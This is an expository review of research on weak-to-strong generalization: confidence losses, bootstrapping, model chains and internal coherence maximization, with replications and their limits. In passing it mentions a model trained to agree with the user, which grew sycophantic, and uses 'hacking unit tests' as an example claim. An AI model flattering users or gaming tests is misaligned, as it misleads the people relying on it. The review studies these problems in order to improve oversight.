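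To address this, Liu and colleagues retrained the student on the examples it was most confident about, using generalized cross-entropy. This consistently improved results across ten pairs of models on image datasets with misleading backgrounds or other features, and it didn't require anyone to mark which examples were atypical. Burns and colleagues had found no benefit from the same loss, but Liu and colleagues also selected examples by the student's confidence instead of the teacher's, and their teachers made a different kind of error.

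In Harris and colleagues' experiments, plain training did not overcome the bias in the training examples, even though the model had already been capable of more balanced answers. They fine-tuned an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on political writing from four partisan viewpoints. An automated judge rated the original model even-handed in 82.0% of cases and the fine-tuned model in 49.8%.

Harris and colleagues recovered part of the loss by stating the viewpoint behind each example during training and then asking for unbiased writing at test time. Even-handedness rose to 64.8%. It stayed at 49.4% when they shuffled the viewpoint descriptions, so the extra text alone did not explain the gain. But the judge was closely related to the model that had written the training examples, and may have scored that model's style more highly.

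They also trained a model to check one-digit sums with a reward that partly depended on agreeing with the user. After plain training, the model accepted 47.9% of wrong answers, about the same as before. When the training prompts described how easily the evaluator was swayed and the test prompts specified a strict evaluator, the figure fell to 21.6%, although three of nine runs did not learn to avoid the error. Writing such descriptions requires knowing the evaluator's bias and how it varies across the training data, so the errors that human supervisors fail to notice in themselves are the hardest to describe.

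## Experiments with losses that reward the student's own confidence

The confidence loss reinforces the student's own prediction, even where it conflicts with the teacher's label. Unlike training prompts that describe the supervisor's bias, it can be used without knowing what the bias is. Burns and colleagues got their largest gains on language tasks with this loss, but it can also reinforce a prediction that was wrong from the start.

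### From entropy minimization to bootstrapping

Grandvalet and Bengio proposed entropy minimization in 2004 for problems with correct but scarce labels. Earlier theory had shown that unlabelled examples are less informative the more the classes overlap. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore assumed that the classes overlap little and expressed this assumption as a preference for confident predictions, weighted by λ. One form of self-training is the special case λ = 1. They argued for smaller values, or for raising λ slowly so that training avoids poor solutions.

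They chose λ by cross-validation, trying several values and scoring each on labelled examples held out from training. On synthetic data with two classes, the average error was 14.1%, compared with 14.9% for a model that ignored the unlabelled examples and 10.4% for one that had every label. In another test, the true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters, so the sparse region between them was the wrong place for it. Cross-validation on the trusted labels then set λ close to zero, which nearly turned off entropy minimization, so the unlabelled examples did almost no harm. A mixture model without such a weight became steadily less accurate as the number of unlabelled examples grew.

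Reed, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping*, applied a similar idea to labels that may be wrong. They trained image models on a blend of the given label and the model's current prediction:

target = (1 − A) × label + A × own prediction,

where A is the weight on the model's own view. "Soft" bootstrapping uses the predicted probability itself, such as 0.6. "Hard" bootstrapping uses the most likely class, which turns 0.6 into 1. The soft version is mathematically equivalent to adding an entropy penalty. The idea was that a wrong label tends to clash with the labels of similar images, so a model that discounts such labels becomes more coherent and gets better at detecting other wrong ones. Reed and colleagues warned that too much scepticism about the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

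The hard version did better in most of the tests. In recognising emotions in faces, it raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%, while the soft version reached 85.6%. The largest gain, from 30.9% to 44.6% average precision, came in detecting people in photographs where many people had no label. An older heuristic, which left the model's few most confident detections out of the loss, reached 44.1%. Most of the gain therefore seems to come from no longer penalising the model for finding unlabelled people, rather than from training it on its own answers.

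In a test on handwritten digits, the researchers replaced a random share of the labels according to a fixed scheme. Hard bootstrapping, applied after ordinary training on the noisy labels, worked best when the weight on the model's own prediction was A = 0.2. A label can still overturn the prediction at that weight, because a label of 0 and a hardened prediction of 1 give a target of only 0.2.

### The confidence loss on a single question

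Burns and colleagues used hard bootstrapping with the teacher's probabilities as labels, and gave the student's view far more weight:

target = (1 − A) × weak label + A × hardened student prediction.

The hardened prediction is 1 if the student's probability is above a threshold and 0 otherwise. Training minimises the cross-entropy between the target and the student's probability. Over the first 20% of training, A rises linearly from 0 to 0.75 for the largest students and to 0.5 for the others.

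Suppose the teacher gives "yes" a probability of 0.3, the student gives it 0.6, and the threshold is 0.5. Gradient descent pushes the student's log-odds in proportion to the target minus the prediction. The last column of the table shows the push when an entropy penalty with the same weight replaces the hardened prediction.

| A | Target | Push with the confidence loss | Push with an entropy penalty |
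|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | −0.30 | −0.30 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | +0.05 | −0.10 |
| 0.75 | 0.825 | +0.225 | −0.002 |

With A = 0, the student moves towards the teacher's "no". With A = 0.5, it becomes more confident in "yes" instead. The entropy penalty is much weaker here, so with it the student still moves towards the teacher when A is 0.5, and the two forces on the student nearly cancel when A is 0.75.

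The difference comes from how strongly each term pushes an undecided student. For a student that gives "yes" a probability p above the threshold, the hardened prediction contributes a push of A × (1 − p), and the entropy penalty contributes A × p(1 − p) × ln(p/(1 − p)), which is zero at p = 0.5. Leaving out the factor A, the push at p = 0.51 is 0.49 from the hardened prediction and 0.01 from the entropy penalty. At p = 0.9, the entropy penalty pushes harder, with 0.20 compared with 0.10. An entropy penalty therefore mainly increases confidence in answers the student already clearly favors, while the confidence loss also makes the student confident in answers it barely favors.

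Once A reaches 0.5, no label can move the student across a threshold of 0.5 on a single question. The target is at least A if the student leans towards "yes", even when the teacher is certain of "no", and at most 1 − A if the student leans towards "no". In the example with A = 0.75, agreeing with the teacher would eventually give a lower loss, 0.27 compared with 0.46, but gradient descent follows the local slope, which leads away from that solution.

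The warm-up therefore matters a lot. If A warms up to 0.75, it passes 0.5 after about 13% of training. A weak label of 0.3 can pull a student from "yes" to "no" only while A is below 0.29, which lasts for just under the first 8% of training. After that, the student can change its answer only through what it learns from other questions or because the threshold moves. If it has not yet learned what the labels mean, the loss will reinforce whichever answer it already leans towards.

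### A threshold that assumes balanced classes

Burns and colleagues set the threshold at the median of the student's predictions in each batch, so exactly half the batch counts as "yes". This keeps the student from becoming ever more confident in the same answer to every question. It made little difference in most of their experiments but helped significantly in a few. It suited their datasets, which had roughly equal numbers of "yes" and "no" answers.

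Using the median as the threshold does harm when one answer is rare. Suppose a batch contains 30 programs, of which 3 have a security flaw. The loss hardens 15 of the student's predictions to "flawed", so at least 12 are wrong, however good the student is. If the teacher and the student both correctly give one of these wrongly labelled programs a 0.1 probability of being flawed, its target is 0.55 at A = 0.5 and 0.775 at A = 0.75. The loss therefore pushes the student towards an error that neither model was making.

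Burns and colleagues noted that with unbalanced classes the share of positives should come from the teacher's predictions. This passes on any tendency the teacher has to flag too many or too few programs. If the teacher flags 9 of the 30 programs, at least 6 hardened predictions are still wrong. Very rare flaws are even harder to handle. If one program in 1,000 is flawed, about 97% of batches of 32 contain none, so any fixed share above zero would mark sound programs in those batches as flawed.

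Two related loss terms need no threshold. One is the entropy penalty, and the other rewards the squared distance of the student's probability from 0.5. Both helped in early tests with linear probes, but generally did worse than the main loss when the researchers fine-tuned whole models. They also gave poor results on highly unbalanced data, which is a serious limitation because people supervising a capable model will often be looking for rare failures.

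### Results on the language tasks

With the smallest teacher and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR across the 22 language datasets from about 25% to nearly 80%. A GPT-4 student with a teacher at about the level of GPT-2 came close to the performance of GPT-3.5. On many datasets, the student recovered almost the whole gap. Burns and colleagues did not use the largest model when tuning the settings, so the result does not come from fitting them to that model.

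The confidence loss did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning for small students. It also gave no benefit or reduced performance on some datasets where the teacher and student were close in size, and on some where larger models did worse even with true labels. For the largest students, a prompt containing a few weakly labelled examples could match or beat plain fine-tuning, but fine-tuning with the confidence loss was generally better.

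Two other measurements suggest that the loss works as intended. The first concerns overfitting to the teacher. When the gap between teacher and student was large, using true labels instead of weak labels to choose when to stop training improved PGR by about 15 points under plain fine-tuning, but by only about 5 points with the confidence loss, so the student was losing less accuracy by imitating the teacher late in training.

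The second measurement is the student's agreement with its teacher, which the loss reduced mainly on questions that the teacher got wrong. If the loss had only made the student favor its own predictions, the student would have been as likely to depart from correct labels as from wrong ones. In a few of the most successful cases, the student agreed with the true answers more often than with the labels it had trained on.

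### A replication, and a student that relabels its own data

EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, tried the loss on open models, with a Qwen1.5 teacher of half a billion parameters and a Llama 3 student of eight billion. It set A to 0.5 and used the median of the latest 32 predictions as the threshold. Four of the 25 datasets were too easy to show a difference between the models. The confidence loss did better than plain training on 16 of the other 21.

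If the loss were equally likely to help or hurt on each dataset, it would help on at least 16 of the 21 only about 1.3% of the time. But tests that also used the size of each difference gave weaker evidence, with one-sided p-values of .135 for the mean effect and .079 for the median. The differences on the five datasets where the loss did worse must have been relatively large. EleutherAI judged the evidence for a benefit weak. It also noted that Burns and colleagues had found little effect for models of about this size, so the replication neither confirms nor contradicts the large gains with GPT-4.

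EleutherAI also had the trained student relabel its training data, then trained a fresh copy of the original model on the new labels. If the first student is more accurate than its teacher, a copy that reproduces the new labels exactly keeps that gain, and a copy that overfits less might add to it. Two rounds of this produced no consistent improvement.

Repeated relabelling lacks one safeguard of the confidence loss, which keeps the teacher's label in every target. After the first round of relabelling, the teacher affects the result only through the previous student. EleutherAI warned that after many rounds the student might converge on whatever is most salient to it, even if that is unrelated to the task. Labels from simple classifiers trained on the strong model's activations did even worse, and students trained on them usually underperformed plain weak-to-strong training.

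### Chains of models of intermediate size

Burns and colleagues also used "bootstrapping" for a different technique. A small model labels data for a slightly larger one, which labels new data for a still larger one, and so on up to the final student. Each student learns from another model's labels, so the method does not reward a student's own confidence. Alignment researchers have long hoped that people could similarly align a slightly superhuman model and use it to help align the next.

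The chess experiments used two intermediate models between teacher and student, with 50,000 new puzzles for each step. This raised PGR, especially for the largest students. With direct training, accuracy levelled off as students got larger, but with the intermediate models it kept rising. Preliminary tests showed only small gains on the language tasks and none in reward modelling.

Burns and colleagues attributed the difference to how much larger the student was than its teacher. In chess, students recovered much more of the performance gap when the teacher was close in size. Suppose a teacher solves 20% of the puzzles, and three larger models would solve 40%, 60% and 80% if trained on true labels. If each model learns from the one before it and recovers 40% of the gap between its teacher's score and its own true-label score, the three students solve 28%, 41% and 56%. If the largest model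 instead learns directly from the first teacher and recovers 10% of the gap, it solves only 26%. On the other tasks, a large size difference did not lower PGR, so there was less to gain from small steps.

That cannot be the whole explanation. Even a direct jump that recovered 40% of the gap would reach only 44% in this example, so a chain should help somewhat wherever each link works equally well. The lack of any gain in reward modelling suggests that later links recover less, possibly because each student passes on its teacher's systematic errors in a form that the next model can easily learn.

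### Changing whose confidence counts

Other losses also combine the two models' predictions, but they differ in which model's prediction prevails. Burns and colleagues tried one whose target multiplies the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to each answer, then rescales them to add up to one. If the teacher gives one of two answers a probability of 0.3 and the student gives it 0.6, the target is 0.18/(0.18 + 0.28) = 0.39. The target always pushes the student toward the answer the teacher favors, though the push weakens as the student becomes more certain. The loss beat plain training on two language tasks but did worse than the main confidence loss. It needs no threshold, so it might suit tasks where the model writes text.

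Guo, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Vision Superalignment*, replaced the fixed weight A with one that varies by image. They wanted the student to rely on itself more when it was confident. The formula as printed does something else. It simplifies to

A = q / (q + m),

where m is the student's highest class probability and q is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's choice. If the two models choose the same class, A is 0.5. If they disagree, A is lower, and it falls as the student becomes more confident. On a yes-or-no question where the teacher's label is 0.3, a student at 0.6 has A = 0.4 and a target of 0.58. A student at 0.9 has A = 0.1 and a target of 0.37, so the more confident student receives the stronger correction.

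On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, the variable weight raised accuracy by 0.1 to 0.6 points over the fixed one. The fixed confidence loss had a somewhat larger effect in the experiments that used only the teacher's predictions, where it beat standard distillation for four of five teacher-student pairs. The biggest gain was 1.2 points, for a student that reached 74.5% accuracy when its teacher had 66.9%.

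*Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gave a theoretical reason to favour confident students. Its upper bound on the student's error includes the average entropy of the student's predictions, so lower entropy makes it easier for the student to beat its teacher. But the bound also includes a residual term that grows with the student's distance from both the truth and a kind of average over possible teachers. Making a student confident can increase both distances, so the theorem does not imply that more confidence is always better.

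Xu and colleagues also studied reverse cross-entropy, which swaps the roles of the two predictions in the usual loss. With a weak label w, it is

−p ln w − (1 − p) ln(1 − w).

Reverse cross-entropy is linear in the student's probability p, so its minimum lies at p = 0 or p = 1. Weak labels of 0.3 and 0.49 both drive the student towards 0. Reverse cross-entropy therefore also produces confident students, but they are confident in the teacher's answer.

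Reverse cross-entropy is robust to low-confidence labels. In one experiment, the researchers moved every label so close to 0.5 that 0.3 became 0.4998. Students trained with reverse cross-entropy remained accurate, while accuracy fell rapidly with ordinary cross-entropy. But every label stayed on its original side of 0.5, so the experiment did not test robustness to additional wrong labels.

The researchers then compared five losses on two datasets of preferences between chat replies, using six pairs of GPT-2 or Qwen models. On the harmlessness data, where students were about 93% to 97% accurate, the confidence loss beat ordinary cross-entropy for only one pair. On a harder dataset, where accuracy was about 66% to 71%, it beat cross-entropy for all six pairs, by between 0.04 and 1.7 points. In every case, one of two losses that combine ordinary and reverse cross-entropy did at least as well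 as any other. One uses reverse cross-entropy only where the teacher is unsure, and the other adds the two losses together. Xu and colleagues also noted that the confidence loss needs careful tuning of its warm-up, which is difficult without true labels.

*On Weak-to-Strong Generalization and f-Divergence* (2025) examined a wider family of losses, each using a different measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. It proved an equivalence between these losses when training includes the confidence term. The choice of measure may therefore matter less than whether the loss rewards confidence.

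### Teachers labelling unfamiliar data

People supervising a superhuman model may face material unlike anything they have judged before. Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues (2025), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts*, studied this by training teachers on one kind of data and having them label another, such as tissue images from a different hospital. Plain weak-to-strong training often failed. The student did worse than its teacher on 11 of 19 types of photo corruption.

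They compared several remedies on image and text tasks. The table gives PGR for plain training, the confidence loss, chains of intermediate models, and Guo and colleagues' variable weight.

| Task and student | Plain | Confidence loss | Chain | Variable weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images, unfamiliar (average of three datasets) | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Images, familiar | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
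| Product reviews, unfamiliar, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.11 | −0.07 |
| Product reviews, unfamiliar, Qwen 7B | 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Product reviews, unfamiliar, Qwen 14B | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Medical exams, unfamiliar, 7B | 0.18 | 0.31 | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Medical exams, unfamiliar, 70B | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Product reviews, familiar, Llama 8B | 0.31 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.18 |
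| Product reviews, familiar, Qwen 7B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.36 | 0.23 |

The confidence loss did worse than plain training in six of the seven text comparisons, including both with familiar data. Many of these differences are tiny in absolute terms. For the 7B model on medical exams, for example, the teacher and the ceiling are less than two percentage points apart, so PGR is a very noisy score. Still, the table shows none of the large gains that Burns and colleagues found. On one of the unfamiliar image datasets, satellite pictures from a different period, the confidence loss lowered accuracy from 25.7% to 24.8%, further below the teacher's 26.2%.

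Chains did better on the unfamiliar images, where they raised the average PGR from 0.02 to 0.07. They did not consistently help on text.

Jeon and colleagues' own method uses several teachers, and the student learns how much weight to give each one. A student could reduce its loss by favouring whichever teacher best matches its own initial predictions, which would reinforce those predictions. To prevent this, the student at first trains only on examples where all the teachers agree and gives the teachers equal weight. The average PGR on the unfamiliar images was 0.16, compared with 0.13 when the weights could change from the start and 0.10 when they stayed equal throughout. As with the confidence loss, a student needs to learn something about the task before its own predictions affect the labels.

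### Methods found by AI agents

Some of the methods that Wen and colleagues' AI agents found in 2026 also rely on the strong model's own confidence. One reached a PGR of 0.93 at predicting which of two chat replies people prefer. It trains a CCS probe on the strong model's activations and uses the weak labels to decide which side of the probe means "better". It then gives little weight to examples on which the probe and the teacher disagree, and trains the student for one pass on the rest.

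After this warm-up, the method makes small random changes to the student and moves it in the direction of those that increase

consistency × confidence

on unlabelled examples. Consistency is highest when swapping the order of the two replies swaps the student's probabilities. Confidence is the distance of a prediction from 50/50, doubled so that it runs from 0 to 1. A student that gives the better reply 0.9 in either position scores 1 × 0.8 = 0.8. One that always gives the first reply 0.9 scores only 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, so the score penalises a bias towards the first position. A student that always prefers the longer reply with the same confidence would also score 0.8. The score cannot tell length from quality, so the earlier steps have to point the student towards quality.

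The agents' label-correcting method weights the student's view according to the teacher's estimated reliability. Suppose the student gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and the teacher answers "no". If the teacher is right 70% of the time on such questions, Bayes' rule puts the probability of "yes" at 0.39, the same as the product loss. If the teacher is right only 55% of the time, the probability is 0.55. The student's view therefore prevails only where the teacher seems unreliable. The method runs for two rounds, in which the student trains on the corrected labels and its new predictions help to re-estimate the teacher's reliability.

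This is more careful than a fixed A, but it estimates reliability without true labels, by comparing the teacher's answers with the strong model's. If the strong model is confidently wrong about a topic, a teacher that is right about it may look unreliable.

The agents' method that failed on coding tasks relied heavily on the predictions the strong model made before training, which were much worse for code than for mathematics. A method that amplifies the strong model's own judgment can improve little when that judgment is poor or hard to elicit.

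### When confidence entrenches a mistake

Suppose that after the warm-up the student is right on 75% of yes-or-no questions and the teacher on 70%, and that they disagree on 15%. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the student must be right on 10 of every 15 disagreements. A loss that always sides with the student would keep those 10 correct answers and 5 mistakes. If the two accuracies were reversed, it would keep 5 correct answers and 10 mistakes.

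The five mistakes may also be related. Suppose a teacher that takes sarcasm literally gives a sarcastic but favourable review a 0.3 probability of being favourable. If the student gives it 0.55, a confidence loss with A = 0.75 and a threshold of 0.5 sets the target at 0.825. If the student gives it 0.45, the target is 0.075. A small difference in the student's initial prediction therefore pushes it toward opposite answers. The student probably represents sarcastic reviews in similar ways, so its predictions for most of them may fall on the same side of the threshold. The loss would then train it to classify most sarcastic reviews correctly or to misclassify most of them with confidence, depending on which side that is.

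Pretraining largely determines which answers the student is inclined to give. The gains that Burns and colleagues found came with large students and familiar kinds of question, where a few examples in a prompt were often enough to get the right answer. If the student is more inclined to predict what people would say, the loss can reinforce that tendency too. The loss recovered little of the gap when the prompt stated the teacher's answer.

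Rewarding confidence also makes some mistakes harder to notice. If both models favour the same wrong answer and the teacher gives the right one a probability of 0.3, plain training leaves the student somewhat uncertain. With A = 0.75, the right answer's target probability falls to 0.075. Anyone using the student's uncertainty to decide which answers to check would then be less likely to check this one.

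Grandvalet and Bengio could detect a misleading preference for confidence because they had trusted labels. A small number of trusted labels could serve a similar purpose here if people used them to check cases where the student and teacher disagree. If the student is right in two thirds of these cases, checking 15 chosen at random will show it ahead of the teacher about 91% of the time. This check requires someone who can reliably judge the answers, and it would not detect mistakes that the two models share.

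## Experiments that search for a coherent set of labels

Internal coherence maximization (ICM) searches for answers to a whole set of questions such that a model can predict each answer from the others. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen et al., June 2025) introduced it for tasks on which human labels are unreliable. Unlike the confidence loss, which works on one question at a time and keeps a teacher's label in every target, ICM has no teacher.

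### Scoring a set of labels

ICM turns each question into a claim to label true or false, such as a proposed solution to a maths problem. To score a set of labels, it shows a pretrained model all the claims but one with their labels, and records the probability that the model gives to the remaining label. It repeats this for every claim. The score is

U = α × Σᵢ log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − contradictions,

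where xᵢ is a claim, yᵢ its label and α a weight. The sum measures mutual predictability. The second term counts pairs of labels that break a simple rule, for example that two different answers to a maths problem cannot both be right.

Wen and colleagues illustrated the score with four claims:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
3. Hacking unit tests is more harmless than writing correct code.
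4. Writing correct code is more harmless than hacking unit tests.

The table adds made-up probabilities to their example. It counts each contradictory pair twice, as the formula in the paper does.

| Labels for claims 1–4 | Probability of each label given the other three | Mutual predictability | Contradictions | U with α = 1 | U with α = 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, true, true, true | 0.95 | −0.21 | 4 | −4.21 | −14.3 |
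| False, true, false, true | 0.9 | −0.42 | 0 | −0.42 | −21.1 |
| True, false, true, false | 0.6 | −2.04 | 0 | −2.04 | −102 |
| False, true, true, false | 0.2 | −6.44 | 0 | −6.44 | −322 |

Labeling every claim true gives the highest score if mutual predictability is the only criterion. When every question in a prompt has the same answer, a language model predicts that answer again, whatever the next question is. Gadetsky, Atanov and colleagues (2025) met the same problem with a similar objective in *Large (Vision) Language Models are Unsupervised In-Context Learners*.

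Requiring exactly one claim in each opposing pair to be true leaves 4 of the 16 possible labelings and rules out labeling every claim true. But it still allows the exact reverse of the correct labeling, which calls lying and hacking harmless. Only the model's understanding of the word "harmless" makes the correct labeling more probable than its reverse.

The penalty also has to be large enough. At α = 50, the value Wen and colleagues started with, the trivial labelling in the table would still have the best score. They found that maximising the score alone left many contradictions, so they added a repair step. When two labels contradict each other, ICM compares the consistent combinations and picks the one with the highest score.

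Gadetsky and colleagues instead gave a bonus for using all the answers equally often. With two answers and their default weight, a labelling with 10% "yes" answers gets a bonus 3.7 lower than an even split. To match the even split's total score, its labels would have to be about 40 times as probable on average. The bonus therefore suits a balanced benchmark but not a search for rare failures.

### Searching, and relabelling in folds

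A thousand claims can be labeled in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways, so ICM can try only a tiny fraction of them. It starts by giving random labels to about eight randomly chosen claims. At each step it picks a new or already labeled claim and gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, given the other labeled claims. It then repairs any contradictions and compares the new score with the old one.

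ICM always accepts a higher score. It accepts a lower one with probability exp(Δ/T), where Δ is the change in score and T is a temperature that starts at 10 and falls during the search. If a new label has a probability of 0.9 and leaves the others as predictable as before, the score falls by 5.3 when α = 50. ICM then accepts the label 59% of the time at the first step but less than 2% at the thousandth. Wen and colleagues lowered α to 20 or 30 when the search rejected too many labels. In their test, starting from labels that were all wrong reduced accuracy only moderately, which suggests that the model's own understanding of the task outweighs the starting labels.

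The finished labels can serve as examples in a prompt or as targets for fine-tuning.

This version needs every labelled example to fit in one prompt, which is impractical when each example is a long conversation. A second version replaces the prompt with fine-tuning:

1. The model labels the whole dataset.
2. The algorithm splits the data into several parts, or folds, and keeps logically related examples in the same fold.
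3. For each fold, it trains a copy of the model on the labels of all the other folds and has that copy relabel the fold.
4. Within each group of related examples, it keeps the most confident label and changes the others to agree with it.
5. It trains the model on the combined new labels and repeats from step 2.

This is close to classical self-training, in which a model can memorise a mistake and then repeat it. With folds, the copy that relabels an example has never trained on that example's current label, so isolated mistakes tend to disappear, but systematic ones can survive. If the model takes sarcasm literally, it mislabels sarcastic reviews in every fold, and each copy learns the error from the other folds. Classical self-training would also have seed labels, which might include a correctly labelled sarcastic review.

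### Accuracy on benchmarks

Wen and colleagues tested ICM on three datasets. In GSM8K, the model judged proposed solutions to school maths problems. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions. Alpaca contains pairs of chatbot replies, and the task is to say which is more helpful and harmless. Each training set had 2,000 to 2,600 examples. They used a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and one with 70 billion for the other two. A fourth task was to tell which of two blog posts a man had written.

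| Task | ICM labels | True labels | Labels from single human annotators | GPT-4o's labels | CCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.0% | 78.1% | – | 75.1% | 67.0% |
| TruthfulQA | 90.9% | 92.0% | – | 81.9% | 63.0% |
| Alpaca | 68.0% | – | 65.5% | 65.2% | 53.0% |
| Author's gender | 79.7% | 80.5% | – | 77.0% | – |

ICM came within about one point of true labels wherever the two could be compared. On Alpaca it beat human labels, but each human training label came from one person, while the test answers were majority votes of four people. Part of ICM's advantage may therefore come from the noise in a single person's judgement.

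The model clearly outperformed people only on the blog task, where five annotators averaged 60% on 100 test pairs. This shows that training without labels can produce a model more accurate than human labellers on a question with a checkable answer. But it is an easy test of superhuman supervision, because the annotators were mostly unsure and did not share a confident false belief that the model could have copied.

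Errors in ICM's labels also did less harm than random ones. When the researchers used ICM's labels as examples in prompts, they got much better results than with true labels randomly corrupted to the same accuracy. Burns and colleagues had found the reverse with fine-tuned students, which overcame random errors more easily than a weak model's errors. The two results are compatible because fine-tuning on thousands of examples can average out random noise, while a prompt holds far fewer examples. ICM's mistakes are also the model's own, so its labels clearly indicate the concept that the model would use anyway, including where that concept is wrong.

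### Training an assistant

Wen and colleagues then applied the version with folds to the pretrained model behind Claude 4 Sonnet to label 5,000 pairs of replies, and trained a reward model on those labels. They trained a second reward model on production-quality human labels. They then trained one assistant against each reward model, and had a reward model based on Claude 4 Opus score both assistants' replies. The two assistants scored about the same on average. The one trained without human labels scored higher on chat and safety, and lower on maths and code.

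Wen and colleagues made a stronger claim in the first version of the paper. In their announcement, a reward model and an assistant based on the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku both beat their human-supervised counterparts. With the stronger Sonnet model and 5,000 examples, the human-supervised reward model was more accurate on average.

ICM did no better than guessing on the poems whose "better" version mentions the sun, a test designed to make it fail. Wen and colleagues concluded that ICM can only bring out concepts that are already salient to the model. They still expected people to write the task description, or a list of principles for the model to apply, and to check that the model interprets the text as its writers meant.

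### How much of the method is needed

In January 2026, Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues tested which parts of ICM produced these results. For each simpler method, they measured how much it closed the gap between an unaided model and one given true labels.

| Method | Gap closed by prompting | Gap closed by repeated fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Examples with random labels | 53–93% | 62–96% |
| Bootstrapping with consistency | 83–100% | 91–99% |

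Random labels contain no information about the right answers, but they help because the examples show the model the kind of task and the form of the answer. On Alpaca, a single example with a random label brought the model within one percentage point of its score with true labels. On GSM8K, random labels levelled off at about 61%, while true labels reached about 68%.

Bootstrapping closed most of the remaining gap. The model first answered some questions without examples. Those answers became the eight examples in each prompt for a second batch of questions, and the answers to that batch became the examples for the final test. Between rounds, the researchers enforced the same logical rules as ICM. Using only the most confident answers as examples added little after the first round.

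This method never computes mutual predictability. A commenter on Wen and colleagues' announcement at first found the results very exciting, but after mentoring follow-up experiments grew more sceptical that mutual predictability was essential. Bootstrapping may still raise it indirectly, since the model sees earlier labels when it chooses each new one. Qiu and colleagues argue that simple bootstrapping approximately optimises the same coherence objective. The experiments therefore call into question the need for ICM's elaborate search.

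The search also requires a lot of computation. Each step involves predicting all the labels assigned so far, so the total computation grows with the square of the dataset's size. Labelling 256 examples with the 70-billion-parameter model took hours on four high-end processors, while bootstrapping labelled 1,000 in about 40 minutes. Canavan and colleagues therefore used bootstrapping instead of ICM.

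Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, the labels reached about 75% accuracy, then fell to about 46% before the search had covered 256 examples. Stopping at the peak would have required true labels to identify it. Other researchers told them of similar problems.

Three details make the original results look better than they should:

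- **A weak baseline.** The original prompts ended in a stray space, after which Llama models expect a number. Removing it improved accuracy.
- **A smaller gap on the blog task.** Shrivastava and colleagues measured about 75% without any examples, where Wen and colleagues had reported about 65%. They measured 78% with true labels. Most of the superhuman ability was therefore available just by asking.
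- **Leaked answers on TruthfulQA.** The logical rule there used the true labels to decide which answers must agree. One question asks for the biggest European city that does not host a national government, and London and Saint Petersburg are both wrong answers. The rule forces them to share a label, so a model that knows London is a capital also gets Saint Petersburg right. Shrivastava and colleagues kept this rule for comparison, so their own TruthfulQA results have the same flaw.

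### Eliciting and teaching

The near-match with true labels held for training sets of about 2,000 examples. GSM8K and Alpaca have more than ten times as many. When Shrivastava and colleagues trained on about 30,000 examples, accuracy with true labels rose by roughly ten percentage points, but most of the label-free methods did not improve, and some collapsed to between 50% and 55% accuracy within two passes through the data. Fixing the labels before training, instead of letting the model relabel as it trained, prevented the collapse, but accuracy still did not rise as it had with true labels. Shrivastava and colleagues did not run ICM itself at this size.

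They suggest that the larger sets teach the model something new, whereas the small ones only elicit what it can already do. To elicit an ability, labels need only indicate which of the model's existing concepts to use. A few examples are enough, some can be wrong, and the benefit soon levels off. Labels that teach must supply information the model lacks, so their accuracy matters and adding more keeps helping. A model's own labels come from the questions and what it has already learned, and they cannot add a fact missing from both.

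How closely a label-free method matches true labels depends on how many true labels were used to set the ceiling. Suppose a model scores 50% unaided, 80% after training on 2,000 true labels and 78% after training on labels it generated itself. Its own labels have closed 28 of the 30 points between the unaided score and the ceiling, or 93% of the gap. If training on 30,000 true labels raises the ceiling to 90%, the same 78% closes 28 of 40 points, or 70%. The figure drops even though the method performs as well as before, because the lower ceiling measured only how well a few labels elicit the ability.

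Wen and colleagues' reward models show a similar pattern. ICM with 5,000 unlabelled pairs beat training on 512 human labels by 15.2% with Claude 3.5 Haiku and 6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. But the Sonnet model trained on 5,000 human labels did better than the one trained with ICM. It scored 66% on two hard sets of test questions, where most of the reward models scored close to chance.

Neither experiment shows what the model learned from the extra labels. It may have learned more about mathematics or what makes a reply good, or it may have learned patterns specific to one dataset, such as its annotators' preferences. Learning those patterns would raise the benchmark score without making the model a better judge on other data. Testing the trained models on data from another source would help distinguish these explanations.

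For superhuman models, the distinction supports label-free training only if the model already has the wanted knowledge. These benchmarks test only whether a method recovers familiar concepts. Shrivastava and colleagues point out that their test sets also had the convenient properties that Canavan and colleagues warned about, such as balanced classes. Shrivastava and colleagues saw no strong reason to expect such techniques to bring out superhuman knowledge where people hold consistent, salient beliefs that are wrong.

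### Opinions, moral judgements and mathematical reasoning

Later work has applied the method to questions where the right answer is what people think. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Moral Values from Language Models* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and Samei, 2026) ran ICM with four open models on 2,024 everyday moral judgements. ICM's labels agreed with the crowdsourced answers at least 81% of the time, about as often as models trained on human labels did. On another benchmark, ICM raised the smaller Llama model's accuracy from 65% to 86% at judging whether an action was clearly wrong, but only from 52% to 60% at judging which of two experiences was more pleasant.

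ICM also cut errors on statements about human rights from 12.0% to 4.1%. The test combines 38 statements with 213 social groups, and the expected answer to a statement is the same for every group. Labels that treat all groups alike are therefore both correct and easy to predict, which makes the test particularly favourable to methods that search for coherent labels.

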